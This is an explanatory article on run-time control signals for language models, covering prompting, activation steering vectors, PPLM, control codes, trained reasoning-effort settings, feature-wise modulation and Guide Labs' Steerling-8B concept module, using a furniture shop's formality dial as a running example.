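# Run-time control signals for steering language models

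## Where an outside signal can enter a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each *token* in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and most people who want a chatbot to behave differently tell it so in writing. Some models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. An engineer with access to a model's calculations can add numbers to them partway through, and a separate program can compute these corrections while the model writes. All of these are *control signals*, which are values that come from outside the model, are separate from the content of the task, and change the model's behaviour on a request without retraining it.

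Suppose a furniture shop's support assistant runs on a model rented from an AI company, and the shop's settings page has a formality dial that goes from 0 (chatty) to 10 (very formal). A customer writes, "Where is my parcel?" The question is the content of the task, and the dial's position is the control signal. If the dial works as the shop intends, the customer gets the same delivery date at 2 as at 9, in different wording.

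More training could also make the assistant formal, but training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that stay the same from one request to the next. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sort ways of adapting a model by what they alter. Fine-tuning, which is further training, alters the weights, prompting alters the input, and steering alters the numbers the model computes as it runs. One of their criteria is reversibility. Fine-tuning is hard to undo, whereas the shop can turn its dial back and restore the old assistant for the next message.

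A model may also change register because the customer wrote stiffly. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can also monitor and control their own internal activity. Neither case involves a control signal, because nobody outside the model has set a value, although a reader who saw only the reply might not be able to tell.

The word "steering" can be confusing because papers use it in different senses. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, use it for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model's behaviour, including prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for changes to the model's internal numbers during a run. *Activation steering* is the unambiguous name for the narrower sense.

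### The path of one token

An ordinary language model takes only tokens, so it has no input for a dial position. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a method for setting how strictly a model follows an instruction, makes this point by comparing language models with image generators. The 7 on the shop's dial therefore has to become text or enter the calculation at a point that wasn't designed to take an outside signal. Models trained to respond to a setting are a partial exception. Finding the possible entry points means going through the calculation in order.

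Nearly all large language models today are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. Suppose the assistant has written "Your parcel" and the model must supply the next token. "Is", "has" and "'s" would all fit, and "'s" is the casual option.

The model first looks up each token in the text so far in a table it learned during training. The token's row of numbers in that table, called its *embedding*, is its starting *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, this list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Prompting changes the text before the lookup. Other methods, described by Ostermann and colleagues, use training to learn rows that correspond to no word and place them in front of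 the input.

Every layer then updates the hidden state of "parcel" in two steps, attention and feed-forward. Attention brings in information from other tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. From the hidden state of "parcel" the model computes a *query*, and from each token up to that point a *key* and a *value*. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value comes across:

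$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $i$ is the position of "parcel", $j$ runs over that position and all earlier ones, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that the match produces. The weights for a given $i$ add up to 1. Each layer runs several of these sums side by side, and a further matrix converts each result back to the length of a hidden state. From outside, a program can enlarge the weights on chosen words, such as a sentence in the prompt that asks for formal language. It can also alter the keys and values that the model has stored for text it has already processed.

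The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and an outside signal can hold any of them at a fixed value.

Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, and Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update of a whole layer as

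$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{att}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{ff}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of the layer, $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state that comes in, $\Delta_\ell^{\text{att}}$ is what attention adds, $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ff}}$ is what the feed-forward step adds, and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that goes on to the next layer. (The feed-forward step works on the state after attention has made its addition, a detail that the formula hides.)

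This running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer deletes it. An engineer can send an outside signal through the same channel by adding $\alpha v$, where $v$ is a *steering vector*, for example a direction associated with formal language, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. This addition has the same form as a layer's own, and all later layers work from the altered sum. Later layers may remove the signal, though, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention units delete what other layers have written.

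After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales the hidden state. The matrix $W_U$ converts the result into one score, or *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Before softmax, the shop's software could subtract a fixed amount from the score of "'s" and of every other contraction. A sampling routine then draws one token. Outside settings already influence this step. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. The chosen token is added to the text and the whole pass runs again, so a signal can act at one token or at all of them.

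Where a signal enters a model greatly affects how well it works. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments from 2022 that tested whether adding one vector could make a frozen GPT-2 model reproduce a given sentence. The model had 117 million weights, which is small by present standards. An optimiser searched for the best vector for each sentence, and the researchers scored the result with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect copy. Vectors added at the embedding scored 34, those added at layers 6 and 7, in the middle of the stack, scored 100, and those added at the output matrix scored less than 7.

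Copying a sentence is a much stricter task than sounding formal, so there is little reason to expect those numbers to carry over to a formality control. Measurements on newer models may explain part of the pattern. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and tracked when the eventual next token becomes readable in the residual stream. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where that token already ranks first rises from 20% to 35%. The middle layers, about 59% of the total, narrow the candidates, and the last fifth writes the chosen token in the form that the output matrix needs. A signal that enters at the output matrix arrives after all of these stages. It is less clear why the embedding did so poorly.

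### Four control surfaces

AI Steerability 360 is an open-source library from IBM Research for building and comparing steering methods. Miehling and colleagues organise it around four *control surfaces*, the places where a method can intervene. In their notation, $p_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $x$ is the prompt.

| Surface | Notation | What changes | The formality dial, as an example | Access needed |
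|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | The prompt, which $\sigma$ rewrites | At 8, software puts "Reply formally" ahead of the customer's message | Only the ability to send text |
| Structure | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | The weights or the architecture | At 8, the server switches to a second copy of the model, tuned on business letters | White-box: the weights |
| State | $p_\theta^h(x)$ | Hidden states or attention during the run | At 8, the server adds a large multiple of a formality direction at a middle layer | White-box: the hidden states |
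| Output | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | The way tokens come out of the scores | At 8, the server lowers the scores of contractions and slang | The output scores, or a setting that acts on them |

*White-box access* is the ability to read or change a model's internal numbers as well as its text. Methods that work on the model's output differ in the access they need. Changing scores requires some access to them, but a shop that asks for five replies and sends the most formal one needs only the text.

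The structural surface only partly fits the idea of a control signal. Producing the second copy of the model is retraining, but a dial that switches between the two finished copies from one request to the next is a control signal, because switching involves no retraining.

State control does not change the weights. It works through *hooks*, small pieces of code that the software calls at a chosen layer and that can change the numbers passing through. Few services for running models allow hooks. Miehling and colleagues built their library on software from Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models, because that software gives access to a model's internals and supports training. It runs significantly slower than programs made for fast serving, such as vLLM, but they regard a recent plug-in that adds hooks to vLLM as very promising.

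### Who sets the signal

Whoever carries out the change needs white-box access, but the person who turns the dial does not. In the example, the AI company is the *provider*, which runs the model; the shop is the *operator*, which builds a product on it; and the customer is the *user*. Anthropic names the same parties in the published outline of its constitution for Claude: itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

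The provider, the shop and its customers could each have some control over the formality dial. The provider decides whether the dial exists and what its range is. The shop might fix it at 7, or let customers choose anything from 4 to 9. A shop that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines is both provider and operator, so it can use all four surfaces.

A program can also set the signal. The shop might run a *controller* that raises the formality whenever a message looks like a complaint. *DIAL* uses a controller at every token. A person chooses a level, and a small network attached to the frozen model computes how far to shift the current hidden state, making no change if the state already meets the threshold for that level. In the paper's examples, a user chooses how Shakespearean a reminder to drink water should sound, a parent chooses how child-safe a scary story must be,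 and a company chooses how firmly its assistant declines to give investment advice.

Settings can conflict, for example when a company wants firm refusals and a user wants loose ones. Miehling and colleagues write that the field has not yet settled who should specify the target of steering, or how.

### From classifiers to steering vectors

Researchers were changing the internal numbers of generative models well before chatbots became common. Ostermann and colleagues trace the practice to image generators of the 2010s and a text model from 2017. In the image generators, moving along a straight line in the model's internal space changed a facial expression. In the text model, holding a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", at a fixed value pushed the text towards a chosen sentiment.

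Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, gave transformers an adjustable version. Their method, PPLM, adapts an idea from image generation: a separate classifier guides the generator. The language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. A small attribute model supplies $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has some attribute $a$, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule,

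$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

so the two together describe text that has the attribute, and nobody has to retrain the large model. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of words on a topic.

At each token, PPLM runs the language model forward and scores the result with an attribute model. A backward pass then finds a small change to the language model's stored keys and values that would raise the score. PPLM makes the change, repeats the procedure (3 to 10 times in practice), and draws the next token from the altered probabilities. On their own, these changes soon produce nonsense that scores well, so a second term keeps the probabilities close to those of the unmodified model. A multiplier, which Dathathri and colleagues call a "knob", sets the strength of the change, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

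"Plug and Play Language Models" (PPLM) tested its method on seven topics, using a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights. Human annotators judged 11.1% of the unmodified model's passages to be on topic, and 46.9% with PPLM's internal changes. Generating several passages from the unmodified model and keeping the one that the attribute model ranked best raised the on-topic share to only 15.8%, while combining the two techniques raised it to 51.7%. The internal changes alone lowered fluency from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

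The internal changes beat ranking by a wide margin on topics, but on sentiment they did no better than ranking when used alone. Ranking alone raised the share of passages with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%. It changes nothing inside the model, although the sentiment classifier reads the model's internal numbers to score each passage. The internal changes alone reached 39.6%, and fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Combining the two methods raised the share to 73.7%.

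PPLM also required a lot of computation because every token needed several backward passes, which steering vectors made unnecessary. Subramani's 2022 work coined the term. It subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones and used the difference as a direction for sentiment. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states produced by two opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples in 2024 to get a more stable direction. An engineer computes the direction once, in advance, so the only extra step during the run is an addition.

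## Models trained or built to take a control setting

A steering vector acts on a model that wasn't trained to use it. Developers can also prepare a model in advance to respond to a control setting. Some train an ordinary model on examples or rewards that depend on the setting. Others build the model with a separate input for it.

### Learning what a label means

Suppose the furniture shop has 50,000 old replies from its support staff. A classifier scores each reply for formality from 0 to 10, and a script writes the score in front of the conversation, for example "formality: 8". A developer then trains the model on these texts in the ordinary way, which means adjusting the weights to maximise

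$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reply, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $a$ is the label. In replies labelled 2, "'s" often follows "Your parcel". In replies labelled 9 it almost never does. The label helps to predict the next token, so training pushes the model to use it. At run time no reply exists yet and the shop simply picks the label. The model then writes the kind of text that carried that label in training.

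PPLM built $p(x \mid a)$ at run time from a language model and a classifier. Training with labels instead puts $p(x \mid a)$ into the model's weights, so each request needs only a few extra input tokens. However, every new attribute requires labelled data and another round of training.

The model also learns to associate the label with any traits that were correlated with formality in the data, because the training objective doesn't distinguish them from formality. If the shop's formal replies were mostly answers to complaints, and so were long and apologetic, then at setting 9 a customer who asks about a parcel may get a long apology.

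Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights, in 2019. They labelled its whole training corpus with *control codes* drawn from information that already accompanied the text, such as the website it was on or the star rating of a review. A user put a code at the start of the prompt to choose a domain or style. SteerLM, from Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023), used labels later in training, when a model learns to hold conversations. Human raters had scored replies for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. The researchers trained a second model to predict those scores, used it to label more conversations, and fine-tuned the language model to produce each reply given its scores. A user could then set a number for each attribute, for example to ask for high quality, no toxicity and moderate humour.

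### How a model learns an effort level

The most common trained setting today is the effort level of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, lists the levels several developers offer. OpenAI's reasoning models take none to max, and Claude takes low to max. The open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 take low, high and max, and Meta's Muse Spark Open takes low to xhigh.

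*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes using reinforcement learning to train the model to follow a reasoning-effort setting. Labelling existing text for this purpose would be awkward because no corpus is sorted by how hard its writers thought. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring kind more likely. Software puts a line at the top of the system prompt that gives an effort value between 1 and 100 and explains that higher values request more thorough reasoning. The model therefore receives the setting as text but learns what the number means from rewards.

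During training, each attempt receives its ordinary reward plus a deduction for length:

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here $b$ is the effort value, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the maximum deduction. The token penalty, $k(b)$, is $k_0$ at the lowest effort used in training, $b_{\min}$, and falls exponentially as effort increases, at a rate set by $\tau$.

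In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 point, $k_0 = 0.2$, $L_{\text{norm}} = 10{,}000$, $b_{\min} = 25$ and $\tau = 25$, and the cap is too high to matter. The model solves a problem 60% of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 20,000, so the longer attempt earns 0.2 more points on average before the length penalty. At effort 25, the penalty for the extra 15,000 tokens is 0.3 points, so the shorter attempt scores higher. At effort 100, the penalty is only about 0.015 points, so the longer attempt scores higher.

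During training, DeepSeek compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem and effort level, so a low-effort answer is never penalized for being less accurate than a high-effort one.

The exponential form has a reason behind it. More reasoning stops paying when its marginal benefit equals its price, that is, when $p'(\ell) = k(b)/L_{\text{norm}}$, where $p(\ell)$ is the chance of solving the problem after $\ell$ tokens. Suppose the benefit of each further token shrinks exponentially, so that $p'(\ell) \approx a\,e^{-\ell/s}$, where $a$ and $s$ depend on the problem. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the preferred length:

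$$\ell^*(b) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

Each extra point of effort then adds the same number of tokens, which is roughly what a person would expect of a dial. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents this as a local approximation, so measured lengths may not follow a straight line. DeepSeek trained on a limited number of effort values and reports that intermediate values produce intermediate lengths.

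### What more effort buys

All the figures in this table come from the developers. Those for GLM-5.3 are from its maker, Z.ai, as *Exstill* reports them.

| Model and test | Effort | Output tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 25 → 100 | about 2.5 times as many | 67.1% → 76.3% |
| V4.1-Flash, MathArena Apex 2025 (hard contest mathematics) | 25 → 100 | 29,100 → 86,100 | 25.3% → 65.6% |
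| V4.1-Flash, DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 25 → 100 | about 2.5 times as many | 66.0% → 74.2% |
| V4.1-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 25 → 100 | about 2.5 times as many | 82.4% → 90.6% |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai's coding benchmark | high → max | about 50,000 → 75,000 | 31.4% → 34.5% |

The gains averaged in the first row vary widely across the eight benchmarks. The score on MathArena Apex rose by 40.3 points, which accounts for more than half of the overall 9.2-point gain if the average weights all eight equally. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model already scores about 90%, rose by 1.3 points.

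DeepSeek's public interface offers customers only part of the range in the table. Its three levels, "low", "high" and "max", correspond to efforts of 50, 75 and 100. DeepSeek reports that efforts of 60 to 80 achieve most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens, while the last step to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for marginal gains.

The effort value controls length much more dependably than it controls accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes accuracy on reasoning and software tasks as rising monotonically with effort, but an appendix repeats the coding tests in three agent programs and finds a less consistent pattern. Token counts rose with effort in every case, while accuracy had plateaus and dips at intermediate settings in most of them. This is roughly what one would expect from the training, since effort changes how heavily the reward penalizes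 tokens, and accuracy improves only where the extra tokens help.

Raising the effort setting doesn't help on some tasks. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested models on 1,200 cases in which they had to decide whether to continue or stop. It detected no gain from low to medium effort or from medium to high, and the confidence intervals rule out differences larger than about 0.02 in either direction. From low to high effort, the mean cost of a decision rose from \$0.00055 to \$0.00075, and the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% to 91.1%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) raised the effort on ToMBench and ToMATO, two benchmarks about what other people believe and intend, and found no significant change in performance.

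At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score of an older model, Sonnet 4.5, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified while using 76% fewer output tokens. This much-quoted comparison changes both the model and the effort setting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the setting.

An effort level can also control reasoning that is not written out. The model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) reasons in its hidden states without producing text. Its developers varied the amount of this internal computation during training, and users choose the amount at run time. The model solved 21% of tasks within two attempts at low effort, 27% at medium and 29.5% at high, and the low setting cost 22% less than the high one. Anyone with access to a written chain of thought can see when it is shorter, but the effects of this setting are visible only in the answer, the cost and the response time.

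### Gain and bias

A setting can also have its own entrance to the network, separate from the text. The usual design rescales and shifts the hidden state:

$$h' = \gamma(c) \cdot h + \beta(c)$$

Here $c$ is the outside signal, $h$ is the hidden state, and the multiplication is element by element. Small learned functions take $c$ and compute the *gain* $\gamma(c)$ and the *bias* $\beta(c)$, which are both lists of numbers as long as $h$. Researchers call this feature-wise linear modulation.

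Take a hidden state of only three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and let $c$ be the shop's dial divided by 10. Suppose training has produced

$$\gamma(c) = (1 - 0.5c,\; 1 + c,\; 1 - c), \qquad \beta(c) = (0,\; 0,\; c)$$

| Dial | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| 5 | (0.75, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5, 0.75) |
| 10 | (0.5, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, −2, 1) |

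When the dial is at 0, it has no effect on the model. At 10, the first number is half what it was at 0 and the second is double. The third no longer depends on the text, because its gain is zero and only the bias remains.

Adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ is the special case in which every gain is 1 and the bias is $\alpha v$, so every hidden state moves by the same amount. A gain multiplies each number in the hidden state, so its effect is proportional to the number's existing value. If the second number stood for politeness, doubling it would strengthen the politeness of a polite passage but do nothing where the number was zero, whereas a bias could introduce politeness even there.

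### Networks modelled on neuromodulation

Animal nervous systems do something similar with chemicals called neuromodulators, which change how strongly neurons respond without rewiring them. Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, built an artificial version out of two networks. The main network turns observations into actions. A second, modulating network reads a context $c$ and produces a short list of numbers, $z = f(c)$, which goes to every neuron in the main network. A neuron with input $x$ then outputs

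$$\sigma\big(z^{\top}(x\,w_s + w_b)\big) = \sigma\big((z^{\top} w_s)\,x + z^{\top} w_b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function, the simple non-linear function that fixes its response, and $w_s$ and $w_b$ are learned. So $z^{\top} w_s$ is the gain, or slope, and $z^{\top} w_b$ is the bias. One shared signal can excite some neurons and silence others, depending on their weights. The extra weights grow with the number of neurons. If the signal changed every connection they would grow with the number of connections, which is far larger.

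Vecoven and colleagues tested the design on three small reinforcement-learning tasks of their own. In the simplest, an agent must hit a target on a line, but it sees the target's position with an error that is constant within an episode and differs between episodes. The context $c$ is the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far. In the first steps, $z$ hardly depended on the error. As rewards came in, $z$ settled at a value that depended on the error, and the gains of the main network's neurons changed with it. Some gains dropped almost to zero, and others changed sign, which inverts a neuron's response.

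Over 15 training runs, the modulated network learned faster on average and reached higher rewards on all three tasks than a standard recurrent network of nearly the same size. On the target task it earned 4,534 points per episode, against a theoretical best of 4,679. The tasks were toy problems without language, and no person set $z$. The same input could take a value chosen by a user, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well a large language model would respond to one.

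Some work on transformers borrows the term "neuromodulation" without providing a control setting. *Neuromodulation Gated Transformer* (Knowles, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) adds a gate near the top of BERT, an older language model that classifies text. The gate is a stack of three extra layers that takes the hidden states as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. The model then multiplies each entry by its number. The arithmetic resembles gain modulation, but the gate's only input is the hidden states, so an operator has no value to set.

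The benefits were also slight. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the gated model averaged 68.64, compared with 68.27 for the original BERT and 66.06 for a version with the same extra layers but no gating. Knowles and colleagues trained each version three times per task and found no statistically significant difference.

### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has taken the built-in approach furthest in a language model. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion weights and is a *diffusion* language model, which fills in masked positions within a block of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Between the last layer and the output matrix sits a *concept module*. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

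$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is a direction for a named concept, such as tenant-landlord law, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is at this token. The $U_j$ are directions for patterns that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. Since the output matrix is linear, each concept makes an exact, separate contribution to every token's score.

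The concept names come from labelled data, as control codes do. An automated system annotated more than a trillion tokens with concepts, and one term of the training loss rewards the model for activating each of a passage's labelled concepts somewhere in that passage. Training therefore ties the labels to the model's internal activations instead of adding them to its input.

To steer, Guide Labs scales a concept's direction to a vector $e_c$ of length 1 and adds $\alpha e_c$ to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. The company picks $\alpha$ for each concept so that the largest possible effect of this addition on any token's score equals a fixed target. If one unit of $e_c$ can raise a score by at most 0.5 and the target is 5, then $\alpha$ is 10. Although $\alpha$ differs between concepts, a single master setting works for all of them.

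Subtracting a concept from the output scores lowers the scores of tokens that point along the concept's direction, but it also raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. To prevent this, the company now subtracts only from the tokens that the concept would have raised.

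### Whether built-in directions steer better

All the measurements of Steerling-8B here are Guide Labs' own. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, with another language model as judge. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The later paper uses a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the concept is present but weak or indirect. If the earlier test used the same scale, the average concept score with steering was slightly below that level.

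Madsen and colleagues ran a harder comparison on 72 randomly chosen concepts and included prompting, where they put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either is low.

| Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
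| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After its main training, the model expressed concepts more strongly when steered than when prompted, but the steered text was much worse. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues say both problems arose because concepts were not injected during training, so the model had not learned to respond to injected concepts.

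They then added four short training phases in which they injected concepts into the model. One loss term rewarded the concept module for registering the injected concept, and another rewarded the model for producing words that express it. A controlled test compared two training runs that differed only in whether they included these phases. The phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but they raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

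The fully trained model's combined score of 1.148 is about the same as the 1.156 for prompting. But the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model, and the further training may well have improved its response to prompts too.

Madsen and colleagues argue that their design suits steering better than an ordinary model does, because other methods must estimate a direction from a finished model's hidden states, while $K_c$ is a parameter the model itself uses. PPLM and work on steering vectors had already steered models without prompts, so the Madsen paper's claim that this is "not possible in other existing models" is wrong.

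The narrower claim is plausible, but these results don't test it because they compare injection only with unsteered text and with prompts. A fair test would compare the built-in directions with directions estimated from contrasting examples, using the same model, concepts and judge, and tuning the injection strength equally well for each. Even if the built-in directions steered better, the result would apply only to Steerling-8B. To recommend the design, Guide Labs would also have to show that it steers better than an ordinary model of similar ability with estimated directions.

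Guide Labs' own results give some reason for doubt. Every concept had a built-in direction after the main training, but a third of those directions still had no effect. The argument also has a gap. The model uses $K_c$ in the concept module, after the last layer, but steering injects it at earlier layers, where nothing in the main training required it to have the same meaning. The improvement came from training with injected signals, and a developer could in principle train an ordinary model the same way with estimated directions.

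Building the directions in has advantages that don't depend on this question. Each direction comes with a name, nobody has to collect contrasting examples, and the effect on the output scores is known exactly at the concept module. But an operator who wants a concept outside the library has to search the unnamed concepts or estimate a direction. Steerling-8B also averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA 3 8B. Guide Labs attributes the shortfall to compute, since the models it compared had 2 to 16 times as much.

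## Changing hidden states and attention in a finished model

Guide Labs gave its model named directions during training. Almost every other open model lacks them, so an engineer who wants a formality dial has to find a direction for formality in the model's hidden states, usually by comparing examples.

### From examples to a steering vector

Suppose the furniture shop runs an open model on its own machines. Its engineer collects 200 customer questions and writes two prompts for each, one with an instruction to answer formally and one with an instruction to answer casually. She runs all 400 prompts through the model and records the hidden state of each prompt's last token at one layer. Then she subtracts one average from the other:

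$$v = \bar h_{\text{formal}} - \bar h_{\text{casual}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{formal}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{casual}}$ are the averages of the 200 hidden states from the formal prompts and the 200 from the casual ones. Parcels, sofas and the layout of a chat appear equally in both sets, so they largely cancel. This leaves the difference in tone and anything else that varied with it. If her formal instruction was also longer, for example, $v$ may partly reflect the difference in length.

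She still has to choose the layer at which to add $v$, the tokens to add it to, and the strength $\alpha$. Engineers mostly settle these by trial: they run many combinations on test questions and keep the one whose replies are formal and still readable. When a customer writes in, the software replaces each chosen hidden state with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and the remaining layers work from $h'$. (A program can also pick $\alpha$ afresh for each request.)

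The effect of a given strength $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$. If the engineer leaves $v$ as the subtraction produced it, a strength of 1 moves a hidden state by the average gap between formal and casual prompts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead rescales every steering vector to length 1, so $\alpha$ is the distance moved. A strength of 8 in one paper may therefore move a hidden state less than a strength of 2 in another.

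### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A hidden state has three entries, and the model can continue in only two ways, "formal" and "casual". The first entry is the score of "formal" and the second is the score of "casual". The third affects neither. Take $h = (0.5, 1, -1)$ and $v = (2, 0, 0)$. Steering gives $h' = (0.5 + 2\alpha,\; 1,\; -1)$, and softmax over the two scores gives

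$$p(\text{formal}) = \frac{e^{0.5+2\alpha}}{e^{0.5+2\alpha} + e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.5 - 2\alpha}}$$

| $\alpha$ | $h'$ | $p(\text{formal})$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 1, −1) | 0.18 |
| 0 | (0.5, 1, −1) | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1, −1) | 0.62 |
| 1 | (2.5, 1, −1) | 0.82 |

The text may change abruptly even though the probability rises smoothly. Software that always takes the most likely continuation writes "casual" up to $\alpha = 0.25$ and "formal" after that. Subramani gives similar examples from GPT-2. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged at strengths 0.5 and 1, but "bland" became "tasty" at 1.5 and 2. Strong enough steering in the other direction turned praise for the taste of a dish into "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

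Many recent models normalise a hidden state by dividing it by its root mean square before they compute scores. With this step added to the toy model, the probability of "formal" is 0.36 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.71 at $\alpha = 1$, and no steering strength takes it above 0.85. Under strong steering, the division also shrinks the parts of the hidden state that $v$ doesn't change. Suppose the third entry helped the model to keep track of the delivery date. Its normalised value is −1.15 without steering and −0.16 at $\alpha = 5$. Heavy steering can suppress the content of a reply in this way, which is one plausible reason why it produces repetitive nonsense.

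A real model also has more layers between the steered state and the scores. These layers may amplify, cancel or transform the change, and attention can carry it to later tokens. Because the layers aren't linear, doubling $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily double the effect on the scores, even though it does in the toy model.

### Adding, setting and rotating

Addition pushes a passage towards formality even if it is already formal. An engineer can instead set the component along $v$ to a fixed value $c$:

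$$h' = h + (c - \hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

The term $\hat v^{\top} h$ is the component of $h$ along the direction. The edit raises or lowers this component to $c$, so setting $c = 0$ removes it.

Rotation turns the hidden state towards $v$ and keeps its length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,(\cos\varphi\;\hat v + \sin\varphi\;\hat u)$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the part of $h$ that lies at right angles to $v$, and $\varphi$ is the angle between $v$ and the new state. In the toy example $h$ has length 1.5 and starts about 70.5° away from $v$, so turning it by 30° leaves it at about 40.5°.

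| Operation on $h = (0.5, 1, -1)$ | $h'$ | Length | $p(\text{formal})$, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 1, −1) | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Add $v$ at $\alpha = 1$ | (2.5, 1, −1) | 2.87 | 0.82 |
| Set the component to 2 | (2, 1, −1) | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| Set the component to 0 | (0, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Rotate by 30° | (1.14, 0.69, −0.69) | 1.50 | 0.61 |

Rotation also weakens the other entries, because they must shrink to keep the length the same. If normalisation came immediately afterwards, a rotation could match any addition, since both keep the state in the plane of $h$ and $v$ and normalisation discards the length. The difference matters when more layers follow, because each layer adds its own update to the residual stream. If steering has nearly doubled the stream's length, an update of the usual size changes its direction less.

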